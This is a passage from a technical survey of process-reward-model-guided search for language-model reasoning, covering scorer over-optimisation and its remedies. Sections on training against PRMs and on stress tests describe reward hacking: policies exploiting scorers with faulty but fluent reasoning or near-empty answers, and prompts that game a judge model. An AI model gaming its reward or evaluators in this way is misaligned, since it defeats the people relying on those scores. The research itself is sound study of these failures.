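### Preferences about the whole plan

Some preferences depend on several steps together. A traveller who likes Italian food best but wants variety should not eat it three nights in a row. If each dinner has a fixed score, the search will pick Italian every night. It can avoid this by keeping earlier dinners in the state and scoring what each new one adds, perhaps 1.0 for the first Italian meal and 0.3 for the second. Whether a plan meets other preferences, such as a relaxed pace, may not be clear until it is nearly complete. The search then has to score finished plans and use those scores to estimate the value of partial ones.

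A role-playing test by Zhang and colleagues may show this effect. Choosing among 16 complete replies scored 3.07, while choosing step by step with tree search scored 3.03, although tree search did better on all their other preference tests. They suggest that exploring varied continuations makes the model drift away from its character. The difference is small, but consistency of character depends on the whole conversation, so a search that scores it one piece at a time can miss the drift.

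Such scores are harder to test than scores for mathematics because only the traveller can confirm that the train was the better choice, while anyone can check the solution to an equation. Benchmarks often use a language model instead of the user to judge responses, so a high result partly measures agreement with that model. A more direct test would fit the weights to some of a person's choices and check whether the score predicts the rest. Few people will make enough choices for a precise result, though. If the score predicts eight of ten choices correctly, the standard error is about 13 percentage points.

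## 2024 to 2026: What happens when search relies on an imperfect score

Every step score contains errors, and a search tends to keep the steps that the scorer overrates. This can lead to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the real success rate stalls or falls.

### How small errors grow

Suppose a policy proposes four equally good steps, and the scorer adds independent random noise to the true quality of each. On average, the highest score will exceed that step's true quality by 1.03 standard deviations of the noise. The excess rises to 1.77 with 16 candidates and 2.34 with 64, even though the chosen step is no better.

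This inflation matters when one right step competes with many wrong ones. In the next table, the right step has a true score of 0.8, the wrong ones have a true score of 0.6, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Candidates | Average score of the best wrong step | Right step ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.68 | 82% |
| 16 | 0.77 | 59% |
| 64 | 0.83 | 38% |

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, use this effect to estimate the largest useful number of candidates:

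$$\hat{n}=1+\exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here Δ is the gap in true quality between the right step and the wrong ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. In the example, Δ is twice σ, so the limit is about eight candidates. Doubling σ lowers the limit to between two and three, while halving σ raises it to nearly 3,000.

The estimate is pessimistic for two reasons. Its approximation overstates the inflation when there are few candidates, and search can still help beyond the point it marks, where the best wrong step's average score exceeds the right step's. With 64 candidates, the search in the table picks the right step 38% of the time, compared with less than 2% for a random pick.

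A search can do worse than picking at random only if the scorer overrates some wrong steps in particular, for example because its scores for wrong steps vary more. Independent noise of the same size on every step can't cause this. Suppose right steps score 0.76 on average with a standard deviation of 0.03, and wrong steps score 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.18. With four steps of each kind, the highest-scoring right step averages 0.79 and the highest-scoring wrong step 0.69. With 64 of each, the averages are 0.83 and 0.92, so the search usually picks a wrong step.

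Errors also accumulate over a long solution. If a right path survives each cut with probability 0.95, it survives 10 cuts 60% of the time and 30 cuts 21% of the time. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* proves that this compounding limits any search that keeps one path and can't go back. Keeping more paths reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

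### Gains on hard problems, losses on easy ones

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, compared search methods on 500 MATH problems, using Google's PaLM 2-S* as the policy. They found that even best-of-N could easily exploit a PRM trained on PRM800K, probably because a GPT-4 model had written the solutions in that dataset, so they trained their PRM on rollouts from their own policy.

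The beam search kept the highest-scoring quarter of the partial solutions after each step and sampled four continuations of each. Lookahead search generated up to three further steps before scoring a candidate. All the methods ended with a vote weighted by the PRM's scores, and budgets reached 256 solutions per problem.

With small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-N. Its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind. Lookahead search generally did worst at the same budget, although looking ahead should make the scores more accurate. Part of the reason is that looking three steps ahead makes each sample count four times toward the budget. Some high-scoring solutions ended in repetitive steps that added almost nothing, and others were only one or two steps long.

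The results depended on problem difficulty. Snell and colleagues divided the problems into five equal groups by how often the policy solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On the next two, beam search was consistently more accurate than best-of-N. No method made much progress on the hardest group. Each group has only about 100 problems, so differences of a few points within a group could be due to chance.

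Snell and colleagues suggest that the PRM is mostly right about easy problems, so more search mainly amplifies its remaining errors. A rough calculation shows that the policy's accuracy matters too. Suppose a solution needs ten correct steps in a row, and a search samples four candidates for each step and keeps one. In the last two columns, the scorer picks a correct step 80% or 95% of the time when at least one candidate is correct.

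| Problem | Share of the policy's steps that are right | One solution | Best of 4, perfect final choice | Search, 80% scorer | Search, 95% scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 63% | 1% | 4% | 9% | 50% |
| Easy | 95% | 60% | 97% | 11% | 60% |

The search generates about as much text as four full solutions. On the hard problem, even the 80% scorer beats a perfect choice among four solutions, because the policy rarely gets all ten steps right without search. On the easy problem, the 95% scorer only matches the policy's result without search, since 95% of the policy's steps are already right. The 80% scorer would do worse there than picking steps at random, which is possible only if it systematically scores certain wrong steps above right ones.

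Choosing the best method for each level of difficulty nearly matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. But this saving doesn't count the 2,048 samples per problem used to estimate difficulty.

### Why DeepSeek gave up PRMs and MCTS

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), briefly describes the company's failed attempts to use process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search.

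It gives three objections to PRMs. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Their correctness is also hard to judge, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a policy trained against a PRM learns to exploit it, and retraining the PRM takes more computation and complicates the process.

DeepSeek wanted to use MCTS to improve the policy and a value model together over repeated rounds, as AlphaZero does for board games. Text has far more possible continuations than chess, so DeepSeek limited how far each state could branch, but this limit could trap the search in mediocre solutions. The value model guided every step, and it was hard to train it well enough for each round to improve on the last.

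DeepSeek instead trained the first version, R1-Zero, with rewards for a correct final answer and the required format, both of which a program can check. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It also learned to check its work and try alternatives within a single trace, so it did some of the exploring that a separate search would otherwise do.

These objections mainly concern large-scale training. *DeepSeek-R1* accepts that a PRM is good at ranking finished solutions and can assist a guided search, and that MCTS can improve answers when it has a value model trained in advance. The paper also gives no measurements of the failed attempts, so readers can't tell how close they came to working.

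### Repeated sampling overtakes guided search

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) tested whether guided search keeps its advantage as the number of solutions grows. The policies were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. The scorers were a value model trained on final outcomes and a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. The beam search sampled eight continuations for each path it kept.

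Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is right. The table shows the difference in coverage, in percentage points, between the search with DeepSeekMath and the same number of independent solutions.

| MATH level | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
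| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

The search did better with one solution but worse with 32, even though it generated far more text per finished solution. The gap at 32 was wider on difficulty levels that Yu and colleagues had left out of the training data.

To find the cause, they ran rollouts from the candidates at each pruning step. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches guided by the value model, the search at some step discarded every candidate path that could still reach the right answer. In the remaining failures, the policy at some point proposed no such path.

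However, coverage favours independent sampling. Solutions from a beam search often share their opening steps, so 32 of them contain fewer different ideas than 32 independent ones, even if the scorer is good. Higher coverage also helps only if something, such as a proof checker, can recognise the right solution. With a single solution, coverage equals accuracy, and the search was more accurate than independent sampling at every level.

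This helps explain why Snell and colleagues found that search helps on harder problems, while this study found larger deficits on them. They measured the accuracy of the single answer the system returned and counted all the beams toward the budget. Both studies found that the relative performance of guided search fell as its budget grew.

Yu and colleagues also tried relying less on the scorer by choosing paths at random, with higher odds for paths with higher scores. The search then kept a viable path more often in every setting, by up to 11.8 points on problems unlike the training data. They measured only how often the search kept a viable path, so the effect on final answers is unknown.

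### No gain over best-of-8 across 23 problem sets

In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (October 2025), Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi ran a broader comparison of final answers on 23 sets of maths problems. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the policy and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the scorer.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At least one of eight solutions is right | 79.8% |
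| Best of 8, ranked by the last step's score | 72.7% |
| Best beam search | 71.9% |
| Best of the next steps, chosen greedily | 71.6% |
| Vote of eight | 71.4% |
| MCTS | 71.2% |
| Best-first search | 46.0% |

Beam search and MCTS were not significantly worse than best-of-8, but they generated many more tokens. Best-first search did far worse than all the other methods. It stopped at the first finished solution it reached, so it had no other answers to compare.

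The first row shows that the policy often generated a correct answer that the PRM did not select. Choosing perfectly among the same eight solutions would have added 7.1 points, far more than the differences among the leading methods.

Cinquin and colleagues also measured the correlation between the PRM's scores and whether the final answer was right. It was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. They conclude that the PRM is less reliable for early steps, which would explain why MCTS performed relatively well, since it used only the scores of finished solutions.

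Some of that fall would occur even with a perfect scorer. If a partial solution has a true value of 0.5, half of its continuations will succeed and half will fail, and no score can predict which. The outcome is less certain at early steps, so their scores must correlate less with it. The correlations therefore don't show how much of the fall comes from errors in the PRM, although the search has weak information either way. The scores also tracked correctness better on GSM8K and MATH, the sources of the PRM's training data, than on the other sets.

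Wider beams didn't help reasoning models either, according to *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025). The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B dropped sharply once the beam size exceeded two, and results for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B stayed flat or declined. These comparisons changed only the beam size, so they can't show whether a better scorer would have helped.

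### The same search with two scorers

Dalal and colleagues compared two scorers in an otherwise identical search. One used the policy's own perplexity, giving higher scores to text with lower perplexity, which is text the policy assigns a higher probability. The other was the Math-Shepherd PRM. They tested both on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. With a beam width of four, the search chose among 16 candidates at each step.

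| Policy | Change with perplexity, width 4 | Change with the PRM, width 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | About 0 | +3.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.4 points | +6.2 points |
| Mistral 7B | −3.9 points | +8.9 points |

The changes are relative to a single solution with no selection. Whether the search helped or hurt therefore depended on the scorer, and the weakest policy gained most from the PRM. However, Dalal and colleagues did not compare the search with best-of-N at the same budget, so their gains don't contradict Cinquin and colleagues' result. They also couldn't test whether the PRM would fail with wider beams, since a width of four already took about a week on one processor for each subject and repeat.

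### When a policy trains on the score

Training optimizes a score much more strongly than search does. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on AIME problems with a PRM's score as its only reward. The reward rose above 0.9, close to the maximum, while accuracy stayed below 4%. They attribute 43% of the increase in reward to style.

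The policy learned to exploit each scorer differently. With a PRM from the company Skywork, it wrote elaborate but faulty reasoning. With the Qwen PRM, it avoided errors by writing very little and doing no real work on the problem. The policy could hardly solve AIME problems before training, so there were few correct solutions to reinforce. A stronger policy might have learned to raise its reward by solving problems correctly.

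Tiwari and colleagues also changed finished solutions and rescored them. Rewording, which should not affect the score, moved most scores by less than 0.1. When they paired a solution with the wrong problem, the Skywork PRM typically lowered its score by about 0.8, but the Qwen PRM often left it unchanged. When they inserted false assumptions, the Qwen PRM rejected some solutions completely but missed the false assumptions in many others. Text optimised to fool the PRM raised the scores of flawed solutions with some PRMs but not with all.

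They conclude that PRMs detect fluent writing and do not verify reasoning. These results don't fully support that, because both PRMs detected some logical faults. The results do show that a PRM can perform well on ordinary solutions and still fail when a policy adapts to it.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes over-optimisation by training from over-optimisation by selection. Best-of-N can only return a solution the policy has written, so it returns a particular faulty solution at most N times as often as the policy writes it. If the policy uses a certain trick in one of 10,000 solutions, at most 0.16% of best-of-16 answers will contain it. Training has no such limit, because each update can make a rewarded trick more likely until nearly every solution uses it.

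Step-by-step search falls between the two. Choosing among 16 candidates can make a step up to 16 times as likely, and the search repeats this choice at every step. Over ten steps, a trace that the policy would almost never write can become a common result. This is one reason beam search exploits a PRM more than best-of-N, even when both use the same scorer and the policy stays fixed.

Revising a prompt can also exploit a score. Wahi describes a system in which a new prompt raised a judge model's approval rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge tended to approve, but the system was no better at identifying defects.

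### Measuring doubt and keeping different paths

One remedy is to check how stable a high score is before trusting it. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) scores the same step several times while randomly switching off parts of the PRM. If the scores vary widely, the step is probably unlike the PRM's training data.

In an example from MATH, a step with a calculation error scored 0.85 and a correct alternative scored 0.76. Repeated scoring gave a standard deviation of about 0.18 (variance 0.032) for the wrong step and 0.03 (variance 0.001) for the correct one. Subtracting one standard deviation from each score would rank the correct step first, at 0.73 to 0.67. The system instead evaluates promising but uncertain steps further, and a trained controller decides how to divide the budget.

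Song, Ma and colleagues prove that ignoring uncertainty can reduce accuracy in proportion to the number of steps. For example, suppose 20% of the choices include an unfamiliar step, the search gets half of those choices wrong, and each mistake lowers the chance of success by 0.1. The expected loss is then 0.01 per step, or 0.1 over ten steps. They also prove that the loss grows more slowly if the system averages more repeated scores as the solution gets longer.

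The better guarantee assumes that the repeated scores average out to the true quality. But a PRM may give a wrong step a high score every time, in which case the variance is low and averaging does not correct the mistake. Song, Ma and colleagues report that their search is more accurate than other guided searches on MATH and AIME 2024 with several policies and PRMs, so unstable scores do seem to help identify some errors.

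*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* addresses errors that similar steps share. If a beam fills up with near-copies of one overrated step, a single error can ruin all of them. The method therefore chooses the group of paths with the highest value of:

$$J=\sum_i s_i-B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}}$$

Here sᵢ is the score of path i, and the sums cover the paths in the group. K measures similarity, from 0 for unrelated paths to 1 for identical ones, and B sets the strength of the similarity penalty. Suppose two nearly identical paths score 0.90 and 0.88, an unrelated path scores 0.80, and B is 0.3. The two similar paths total 1.78 − 0.3 × √4 = 1.18. The first path and the unrelated one total 1.70 − 0.3 × √2 ≈ 1.28, so the search keeps this pair.

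The method needs no further training. It improved PRM-guided search by 17% to 35% on average and beat the other methods in 14 of 16 settings. The argument for it depends on the PRM making similar scoring errors on paths that look similar. If the PRM also makes the same errors on paths that look different, variety gives less protection.

### Going back

Another remedy is to let the search undo a bad choice. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) show in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that, if each step is final, small errors in a value model can increasingly distort the results as solutions get longer. In one of their examples, the score arrives one step late, so the search can't use it to choose a step but can use it soon afterwards to check whether that step was good.

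Their method, VGB, moves through the tree at random. From a partial solution s, it gives these weights to moving forward with step a and to removing the last step:

$$\text{forward: }\pi(a\mid s)\,\hat V(s,a)\qquad\text{back: }\hat V(s)$$

Here π is the policy's probability for the step and V̂ is the estimated value. Suppose s has an estimated value of 0.6 and the policy offers two equally likely steps. If those steps lead to values of 0.8 and 0.4, the forward weights add up to 0.6, so the search is as likely to move forward as back. If both lead to a value of 0.1, showing that the estimate for s was too high, the forward weights add up to only 0.1, and the search goes back 86% of the time.

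Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB avoids the growth in error if the estimated values are always within a fixed factor of the true ones and the system can check finished solutions exactly. Under these conditions, VGB produces correct solutions in nearly the same proportions as the policy would. The bound on the number of moves grows roughly with the cube of the solution's length, so a solution ten times as long could need about 1,000 times as many moves. A value model that gives a viable path a score of zero breaks the first condition, because zero is not within any fixed factor of a positive value.

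The experiments covered small tasks, such as completing sequences of brackets and writing test cases for a short Python function. VGB balanced accuracy and variety well on the brackets, and the lengths of its test cases were closer to the correct distribution than those from a search that never backtracks. These results support the theory, but they don't show how well the method would work on long mathematical solutions.

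Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth*, tested a way to backtrack with less computation on harder tasks. Their width-limited tree search keeps at most W partial solutions at each depth. If every state has four branches, an ordinary tree has about a million states at depth ten, while a limited tree with W = 4 has at most 40 states across its first ten levels.

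The search extends one partial solution at a time, using a rule similar to UCT. Once a level is full, the search can extend only partial solutions at that level or deeper. This forces it towards complete solutions, but also prevents it from returning to a very early mistake unless it frees some space. So after finishing a solution, it can delete other partial solutions that begin the same way and try different ones.

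The next table shows each policy's average accuracy over four problem sets, with the number of tokens it wrote per problem in brackets. The Llama experiments used a trained PRM to score steps. The Qwen experiments had each model score its own steps, and they used harder problems.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 39.6% | 24.9% | 31.5% |
| Best-of-N | 54.3% (15,100) | 30.7% (39,300) | 38.8% (36,400) |
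| Beam search | 56.9% (10,400) | 34.4% (49,300) | 40.7% (47,900) |
| MCTS | 56.1% (65,100) | 35.0% (110,500) | 41.2% (115,400) |
| Width-limited search | 62.4% (21,300) | 38.4% (32,900) | 45.7% (29,700) |

The new method beat best-of-N by about seven to eight points. Beam search and MCTS also beat best-of-N, unlike in Cinquin and colleagues' experiments, but the two studies used different policies, scorers and tasks. MCTS gained two to four points over best-of-N but used about three to four times as many tokens.

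Some of the test sets are very small. Llama's gain on AMC 2023 was 15 points, or six of 40 problems, and it accounts for almost half of the model's average gain. Xu and colleagues also left out a plain majority vote, which came close to the best searches in Cinquin and colleagues' comparison. Xu and colleagues' token counts cover only the policy's text, so they understate the search's compute relative to best-of-N if the search calls the scorer more often.

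### Stress-testing the scorer

Developers can also look for a scorer's weaknesses before a search finds them. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) started with correct GSM8K solutions and searched for edits that made the answer wrong but raised the score. They kept the worst case of each type and size of edit so that the results would cover several weaknesses rather than many versions of one.

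For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, averaging the step scores produced 44 such cases, while using the minimum produced only one. The largest increase with the average was 0.294. Padding explains the difference. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.70, and adding three more steps that score 0.9 raises the average to 0.80 but leaves the minimum at 0.3. Rewriting the weakest step can still raise the minimum. A second PRM showed the same pattern, but its largest increase was only 0.005.

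Training the Qwen PRM on the failures found earlier reduced the rate of successful edits from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4% in a new round of tests, without lowering best-of-4 accuracy. The variety of the training cases made no clear difference, so the improvement came from training on failures in general.

Such tests can't prove that a scorer is safe. In a simulated example with 576 types of weakness, Shihab and Afrin found and repaired 96% of them. The worst weakness left was still 62% as severe as the worst at the start, and a search for high scores may find it.

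### When search still pays

Guided search is most likely to help when the policy can propose the right steps but rarely combines them into a full solution, as with the problems in Snell and colleagues' two middle-to-hard groups. If the policy already solves most problems, voting or best-of-N is a safer use of compute.

The scorer also has to be accurate on the policy's own partial solutions. In the 2024 tests with simulated scorers, tree search began to outperform the other methods when the scorer was about 90% accurate. A PRM trained on another model's solutions, or on easier problems, may fall short of that even if it does well on a benchmark.

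A good scorer can make a small model competitive with a much larger one. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B with PRM-guided search was about as accurate as Qwen2.5-32B on three sets of maths problems. The larger model needs roughly ten times as much computation per token, so the search saves computation only if the small model and its scorer together use less than about ten times what the small model would use to answer without search.

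Guided search is better suited to small budgets than large ones. If a proof checker or a complete set of tests can verify answers, a developer with a large budget may do better to sample many independent solutions, since Yu and colleagues found that these include a right answer to more problems. Without such a checker, the developer must again rely on the scorer to pick the final answer, and extra solutions also create more chances for a wrong one to score highest.

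A developer can find the point where more search stops helping by running the search on problems with known answers and doubling the amount of search several times. If the average score of the chosen solutions keeps rising while their accuracy falls, the search has started to select wrong solutions that the scorer rates too highly. That point may come sooner on new kinds of problems, so the test problems should resemble the ones the system will solve.
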